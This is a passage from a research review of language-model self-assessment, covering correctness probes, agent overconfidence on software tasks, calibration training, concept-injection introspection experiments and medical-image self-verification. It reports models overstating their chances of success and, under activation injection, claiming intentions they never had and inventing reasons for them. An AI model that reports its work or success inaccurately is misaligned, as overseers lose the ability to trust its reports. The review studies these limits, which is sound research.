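Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a network's activations contain more information about whether its answer is right than earlier work had recognised. Probes worked best at the part of a reply that gives the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe at that point had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the better of two versions of P(True).

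The gap varied widely. With Llama 3-8b-Instruct on the same questions, the probe scored 0.83, and taking the lowest token score in the answer gave 0.79. On Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, the probe scored 0.92 for the Mistral model, while P(True) scored 0.45 at best, slightly worse than chance.

This comparison favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question and P(True) was not. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than from knowledge that the model had but failed to report. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task worked on another only when both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise, it was no better than the token probabilities, which need no training. Using a probe on a new kind of question will therefore probably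 require new labels.

They also found cases where the activations favoured the right answer to a question while the model kept giving a wrong one. All four models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

### Agents that expect to succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily with general ability among the Claude models, but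 the other two families showed no such trend.

Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models then attempted 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. After every command, the agent estimated its chance of success. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first command for only four of the ten models.

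The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, one agent did the work and another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the software but not run it. It then judged the first agent's progress at three points during the work, and it read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) at the end. In one version of the final check, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The average estimates were:

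| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after reading the finished patches. Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated its success rate by ten percentage points three quarters of the way through, although the abstract describes all the results as overconfident. Its drop in confidence didn't help identify failures, because its confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 points on those it didn't.

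Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures either. The AUROC fell for all three models, from between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work to between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards, but with only 100 tasks these differences could easily be chance. A plausible patch may raise an agent's confidence even when it is wrong. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45% because the agent thought it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the work because the patch's logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. The estimating agents couldn't run any code, so an agent that can test its own patch might do better.

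The two studies seem to disagree about how confidence changes during a task. It rose for the Sonnet models in the first study but fell in the second. The studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in questions may matter as much. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task for its chance of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an evaluating agent whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.

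Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on failures (12 points) as on successes (11 points), a correction that anyone with a record of past outcomes could make by arithmetic. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, which would be more useful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

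Consulting all three models would not have helped much. Before work began, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### How much better are stronger models?

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. The models were GLM-5.2, which is large, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have nine billion weights each. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, the average estimate was too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models gave lower estimates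 for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell by more.

GLM-5.2's gap may be smaller because it solved more tasks, not because it assesses itself better. It solved 73% of the TBLite tasks on a single attempt, so it could have overestimated its success by at most 27 points. Tmax-9B solved 55%, so it could have overestimated by up to 45 points. Each model's actual gap was about half of the largest possible one. As models get better at a task, their overconfidence will shrink even if they keep predicting success on nearly every attempt.

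Sometimes a model seems to estimate how hard a task looks rather than its own chance of success. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of solving a task involving a login system. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

A model's estimates can be compared with those of a forecaster who ignores the task and always gives the model's average success rate. On TBLite, that forecaster would have an average Brier loss of about 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 for GLM-5.2, while the model's own estimates had a loss of 0.21. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster would have a loss of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest losses from any estimate made before or after the work,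 or from a combination of the two, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

So a record of past results on similar tasks was a better guide than any of these uncorrected self-estimates. The self-estimates may still help to rank the tasks, and someone with such a record could use it to correct self-estimates that are too high or too low overall.

The newest closed models in these studies are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The mixed trends that Barkan and colleagues found give little reason to assume that self-assessment has improved as fast as ability.

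### What models do when errors are costly

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could do. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see their results on earlier contracts and were instructed to learn from their failures.

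Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mostly by declining more contracts, and their discrimination improved only slightly. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% at the end. Their choices closely matched their stated estimates, which suggests that the estimates reflected the expectations they acted on. But the contracts used tasks that either all the original models could do or none could, so a model could have earned the maximum profit by judging how hard each task was in general, without knowing anything specific to itself.

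*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested 17 models without asking them for a confidence estimate. Each model first took a test alone. In the "Delegate Game", it could then answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate whose record it had seen. To help the team, it should delegate the questions it was likely to get wrong. A model might judge difficulty from cues such as a question's length or topic, so Ackerman controlled statistically for several of these. After these controls, the correlation between answering a question correctly on the first test and choosing to answer it in the game was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

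This measure is demanding because a model can be rightly unsure of an answer and still guess it correctly. Ackerman therefore also looked at how evenly each model had spread its probability over the options on the first test. That spread predicted the model's later choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who was always right, so their choices revealed little about what they knew.

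Not every model in this game was overconfident. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same work, found that Grok-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash delegated too rarely.

The "Second Chance Game" tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. Because it can't see the previous answer, it has to work out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the models that their answer was lost and asked them to choose again. Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the effect was modest. Some may have managed this by answering more randomly, since Grok-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash spread their probability more evenly over the options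 than before. Randomness doesn't explain the success of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which spread their probability less evenly.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can improve self-assessment if it uses real outcomes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to complete household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. One part of its reward was:

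1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier loss turned into a reward, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of success.

The average gap between confidence and actual frequency fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of that improvement could have come from lowering every estimate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but the failures took more steps.)

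Discrimination also improved, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara focused on these early steps because the length of failed attempts makes results for all steps misleading. Over all steps, a rule that assigned higher confidence to earlier steps, without using the model, did at least as well as every trained version.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Here the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no statistically significant improvement. The model had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts. This is probably because the model often either succeeds at all six practice attempts at a task or fails all six. The reward then pushes its confidence in the same direction on every attempt, so the model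 learns about the task but not about what makes one attempt better than another.

A user could rely on such a model to help decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to notice when an attempt at a feasible task is going wrong. In TextWorld, another text game, training did help the model tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt.

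## Can a language model observe its own internal states?

A language model's report about its own internal state adds information only if it draws on something an outside observer lacks. Suppose a model writes a rambling answer and then says it was confused. If it inferred this by rereading the answer, any other reader could have done the same. But if the report depended on the activations that produced the answer, it might reveal confusion that doesn't show in the text. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs.

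Researchers have tested whether models can report their confidence, their settings, their preferences and "thoughts" that an experimenter has planted in them. They agree that introspection is more than a lucky guess about oneself, but they disagree about what else it requires.

### What counts as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. In one of their examples, a model wrote a sentence and could then correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words.

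Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that the model was inferring its temperature from the style of its sentence. As Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues describe in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. A different model could also infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and self-reflection gave the first model no advantage. Song and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspective only if it is more reliable than any process that a third party could use with no more computation and no special knowledge of the situation.

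*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report of its own state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the model must have what Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation, meaning that it registered a fact about its state before or while reporting it.

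The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to output the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may output "I am thinking about" because the question invites that opening, then "love" because of the stimulation. The report is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model may not have registered anything about that state before it produced the word.

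The temperature report can meet Comsa and Shanahan's definition, since the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the report, but it fails the other two definitions. Song's standard seems the most useful for somebody deciding whether to rely on a self-report, because it compares the report with other ways a third party could get the same information. Whether a report meets this standard depends on whether the third party can see only the text or can also inspect the network.

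### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing two models, A and B. They recorded A's behaviour and used the record to train A to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as which of two options it would choose. They trained B on the same record to make the same predictions about A. On new questions, A predicted its own behaviour better than B did, so A seemed to be using information that wasn't in the record. The advantage appeared only on fairly simple tasks.

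A may have succeeded without monitoring itself. Somebody who wants to know how they would answer "What is the capital of France?" can just answer the question and see. A model could do the same internally, by computing its answer and then identifying the requested feature of that answer. B can't do this because it doesn't have A's weights.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Model B may predict model A poorly simply because the two learned from different text or have different built-in tendencies. The researchers tested whether models could introspect about their knowledge of language without extra training. They used a model's probabilities to measure directly which of two sentences was more natural to it, and also asked it about the sentences in words. If the model was introspecting, its answers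 should match its own probabilities better than they matched those of similar models. Lindsey summarises the result as no advantage beyond what one would expect from a model resembling itself more than it resembles any other model.

This doesn't quite contradict Binder's result, since Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves and Song's had not. But it does suggest that a model closely related to A could predict A nearly as well as A can. Self-prediction is also of limited practical use, because an engineer who wants to know how A would answer a question can usually just ask A. It matters more for situations that nobody can safely or cheaply stage.

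Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether language models could report preferences that the researchers had trained into them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things like condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five features. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights behind them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much each feature mattered. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove the models' choices. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, about what guessing would produce. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026).

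Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new imaginary people. It also made the models better at describing preferences they had before the experiment, raising those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. So self-report is partly a skill that models can learn. But an outside observer could also estimate the weights by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them. The models might also have stored a fact about themselves during training, as a person may know that they are stingy without observing any decision as they make it.

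### Labels that a reader could guess

Some researchers ask models to report on their activations directly. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they loved her. The researchers measured each model's activations along a chosen direction, used the result to label each description 0 or 1, and showed the model examples with their labels. The model then had to label new descriptions. Since the labels came from its activations, the researchers took success as a sign that the model could monitor them.

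Singh and colleagues show that the labels could also be predicted from the text. A simple classifier did as well as the model or better using only the network's initial encoding of the words, before any of its layers (stages of computation) had processed them. The researchers then shuffled the labels used to find the direction, so that the new direction was arbitrary and unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

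That is strong evidence that the original task didn't require privileged access. It is weaker evidence that the models lack such access, because finding an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a limited number of examples would be hard even for a classifier that read the activations directly.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When they asked a model to write a sentence that imitated one of the labels, its activations shifted toward that label. But a model that writes a kind sentence will have activations typical of kind sentences anyway. To rule out this explanation, Aoki and colleagues used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their brain activity by trying to raise a score without knowing how it is calculated.

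In this version of the experiment, the model had to write the same sentence 50 times. After each turn, it received a score from a probe that measured, for example, how positive its activations were. In other sessions, the score rewarded the opposite direction or was random. A model that could control its activations should have moved them up in one condition and down in another. On the data set of film-review sentences, positivity drifted upwards in all three conditions. Some comparisons across the four models and three data sets were statistically significant, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

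The task was difficult, and the probes were only 73% accurate on average, so the scores were noisy. All four models were open-weight, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The experiment shows that the earlier evidence of control was inadequate, but a more capable model might still pass.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem of guessable labels by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

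1. Record the model's activations as it is about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for similar requests about other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the bread vector to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

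A model that only says "bread" gives little evidence that it can observe its internal states, because the vector pushes it to talk about bread. Saying that it detects a thought is stronger evidence, because nothing about bread implies that somebody has tampered with the network. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent reply.

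Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models Lindsey tested reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Models usually didn't report weak injections, and when an injection was strong, the injected concept dominated the reply. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

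The explanation in the prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

A detector like this is much more informative when it goes off than when it doesn't. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and has no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the prior probability of an injection is 50%, a report raises it to at least 87%, while a denial lowers it only to about 45%.

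In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the bread vector only after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the conversation. This means an experimenter can make the model claim an intention it never had by altering those activations.

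### Why the model says yes

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. Another researcher found that in a smaller model, Mistral-22B, steering shifted answers to questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" towards yes about as much as it shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts. Injections therefore seem to cause a general bias towards yes in only some models.

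In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, answer yes when asked whether it detects a concept. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, then added the difference between the two vectors in one test and subtracted it in another. In 23.3% of pairs, both versions triggered a detection. If detection depended on a single direction that pushed the model towards yes, reversing the vector would have pushed it towards no.

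They traced much of the effect to features of the network that they call gates. A gate is normally active and promotes the answer "no". A very large number of other features, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance, can suppress it. One might respond to geological terms and another to informal exclamations. When an injection activates enough of these features, the gates shut down and the model can answer "yes".

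To test this account, the researchers returned the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. They also copied the gate values from an injected run into a run without an injection, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

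Before it was trained to answer users, the same model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues used another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to find out which stage of training changed this. The change came with preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour the better one. Randomly shuffling which reply counted as better removed almost all of the benefit. Training the model to imitate good replies did not help.

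Training also makes models less likely to report what they detect. Gemma normally detected 10.8% of weak injections, but it detected 63.8% after researchers removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals. False alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. Another group raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% in a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights just by adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself as much as what it can detect.

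### Something is wrong, but what?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When incoherent replies were excluded, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, depending on the layer. Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

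Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Their other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. In Lindsey's study, "apple" was also one of the two most common answers when a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals raised false alarms.

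Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without knowing its content, and later name the right concept only because the vector still makes them more likely to mention it. Two further results support this. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections in later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer.

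People may do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour after the fact. Lederman and Mahowald think that a real sense that something is unusual, followed by a made-up explanation of what it is, is consistent with this view and still counts as introspection.

The controls give some reason for caution. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. The researchers base their conclusion on the layers where it reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model.

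### Strange thoughts and strange prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual only on the trials where the model's activations were altered, so a model could succeed by detecting either the alteration or just that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials where they left the activations alone but made the prompt unusual, by telling the model at the start that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

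When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, much like Claude. But they also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. This mistake is understandable because neither choice described what had happened, so the researchers added a third choice, "manipulation of the text". Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did well with two choices but failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention, so its results are little help in judging whether it would confuse injection with text manipulation.

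Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into them. Their results show that success in the original experiment doesn't prove that a model can recognise tampering as such, but they don't show that Claude would make the same mistake. The researchers also say that models could probably learn to make this distinction.

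The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lindsey had already suggested that the model might be using a general anomaly detector. The gates in Gemma fit that description. Such a detector would still be useful to an engineer, who can check the prompt for anything strange. If the detector activates on an ordinary prompt, the cause is more likely to be inside the network.

### Finding the altered sentence

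A tendency to say yes isn't enough for a model to locate a disturbance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's activations.

Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. For the released base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6% respectively. A 2026 study by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues, which disrupted activations with random noise, also found that models develop the ability to locate the disruption while learning to predict text.

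This is an impressive score for a model that nobody had trained to discuss itself. However, Rubin and colleagues chose this setting after looking at results for many other settings. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and they added it at the start of the network, where it may have been more like garbled text than a thought. When they added a vector of the same relative strength a few layers later, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

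The information was also easy to find. A probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random. The network's architecture spreads the disturbance to later parts of the text, so learning to report it may take little more than learning to use a strong signal. That wouldn't imply that the model can report other internal states, such as the steps of a calculation.

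The probe's high score also matters for Song's definition, because a developer who has the weights can find the disturbance more reliably with a simple classifier than by asking the model. But the classifier, unlike the model, needed labelled examples, so a self-report could be most useful to somebody who can't inspect the network or has no labelled examples of the state in question.

### Sensitivity, access and representation

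The evidence for causal sensitivity is strong. Researchers can change what a model reports by changing its activations, and in Gemma they have found some of the parts responsible. The evidence for privileged access is also good, in the limited sense that a model can sometimes report a disturbance that nobody could detect from the conversation. Most of that evidence comes from experiments with artificial vectors, and the models tested are older or smaller than the best current ones.

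Nobody has yet shown that a model represents its own states as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on internal information that a reader lacks, but it would represent its own states no more than a smoke alarm does. To look for this kind of self-representation, researchers could test cases where the activations are large without tampering, and cases where tampering leaves their size unchanged. They could also check whether the rest of the network uses the signal as information about itself, for instance by answering more cautiously.

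Even if a model could reliably detect disturbances in its activations, this might not help it find its own mistakes. When a model repeats an error it learned in training, such as the wrong date for a treaty, its activations are normal for that model, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

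## Can a model find the mistakes in its own answers?

A model has a good chance of finding its own mistake when checking an answer takes different steps from producing it. Finding a number x for which x³ + 2x = 33 takes algebra or trial and error. Checking the answer 3 takes only arithmetic (27 + 6 = 33), and the same arithmetic shows that 4 is wrong (64 + 8 = 72). A slip in the algebra won't reappear in the check, because the check doesn't use the algebra.

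Many questions have no such shortcut. If a model looks at a chest X-ray and reports fluid around the left lung, the obvious way to check is to look for the fluid again. This repeats the original problem, and whatever misled the model the first time can mislead it again. The second look may even be worse, because the model now has a plausible answer in front of it.

### Marking its own scans

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a set of tests called VeriMap to measure how well models verify their own answers about medical images. Six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies, drawn from five data sets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, without being told who had written the answer, and marked it correct or incorrect.

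On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. HuatuoGPT's results imply that it also accepted about 97% of its right answers, so it accepted nearly every answer it gave.

Such approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that it accepts 71% of its wrong answers and 81% of its right ones (the approximate rate implied by the paper's averages). Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 486 right ones and 284 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has about a 63% chance of being right, only three percentage points higher than before the check. A rejected answer is still right about half the time.

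One test of Phi-4 shows that a model can accept an answer and also accept its opposite. The researchers took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it to mark a rival answer to each question. It accepted the rival too in 187 cases. Where one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Asking a model about the opposite answer is therefore a simple way to check whether its approval means anything.

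### Its own mistakes and other models' mistakes

A model might accept its own wrong answers only because it marks all answers leniently. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of six models mark the wrong answers of all six, for a total of 122,364 judgements. After accounting for differences in how leniently the models marked and how plausible their mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the marker had produced it. For example, if a model accepts half of other models' wrong answers, it accepts 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 90% at 8.53.

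These models catch mistakes in other models' answers more readily than in their own. This can happen without favouritism. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will accept that date from any model, but if the others make different mistakes, it will seem lenient only towards its own answers.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers had the models retry questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old mistake or compatible with it. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Accepting an answer whenever a second attempt agrees with it would therefore miss most mistakes.

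A model that checks answers by solving the problem again should also be more likely to accept its own right answers. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The difference between the two gaps is statistically significant on average, but without one model, Gemma-4-E4B, it would shrink from about seven points to about three.

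### A better look at the image

The models may have been marking the answers without paying enough attention to the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar one available for the same type of question. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The new image may often have shown the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the images. But after the change, they withdrew approval from wrong answers only slightly more often than from right ones.

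Showing the models where to look didn't clearly help either. For one data set, the researchers had boxes marking the relevant part of each image. Drawing the box on the image lowered the models' acceptance of wrong answers by 8 percentage points and of right answers by 6. Cropping the image to the box lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 14 points and of right answers by 24, but the sample was too small to show that cropping made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

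Giving the models a fact that determined the answer did help. The researchers asked whether the centre of a box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half, and proposed an answer for the models to judge. With no extra information, the models judged correctly 48% of the time. Giving them the box's vertical position for a left-right question, or its horizontal position for an upper-lower question, didn't help (44%). Giving them the relevant coordinate raised the figure to 57%, a clear improvement but still a poor result for models that had the information needed to work out the answer.

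### Testing one difference

Jin and colleagues used these findings to design a better check, called MirageCheck, in which the same model performs every step. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, such as a statement that an X-ray shows pneumonia.

1. In a fresh conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that the X-ray shows a collapsed lung.
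2. The model sees both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. It might ask whether the fine lines of the lung reach the chest wall on both sides.
3. In another fresh conversation, it sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. Finally, it sees that observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The first answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

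The second answer only helps to find an observation that could prove the first one wrong, and doesn't count as a vote against it. Checking for that observation is closer to substituting a root into an equation, because the model has to answer a smaller question than the one it started with. But the method needs a rival answer, so it helps little when the model repeats its mistake exactly.

An early version of the check rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The full version cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to about 45% in the paper's per-model results, or to 39.5% in its per-dataset results. The per-model results also imply that the share of right answers accepted fell from about 81% to 64%.

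If 60% of all answers are right, an accepted answer now has a 68% chance of being right, compared with 63% under the ordinary check. A rejected answer is still right about half the time. The improvement seems real, but the check is still too unreliable for a doctor to rely on.

MirageCheck takes about nine calls to the model per answer. In a comparison on two data sets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary verification calls accepted 76%. On MedXpert-QA, which tests expert-level medical reasoning, MirageCheck was no better than ordinary verification at telling right answers from wrong ones, and neither did much better than chance.

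All six models are small, with roughly four to eight billion weights, and the domain is narrow. Medical images may also be unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, the models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a much larger model would mark something like its own history essay. The difference between checking an answer and solving the problem again applies to models of any size.

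### From checking to correcting

A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong will struggle to correct them. Jie Huang and colleagues made this point in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), arguing that asking a model to reconsider its reasoning can fail unless the model also gets useful feedback from outside.

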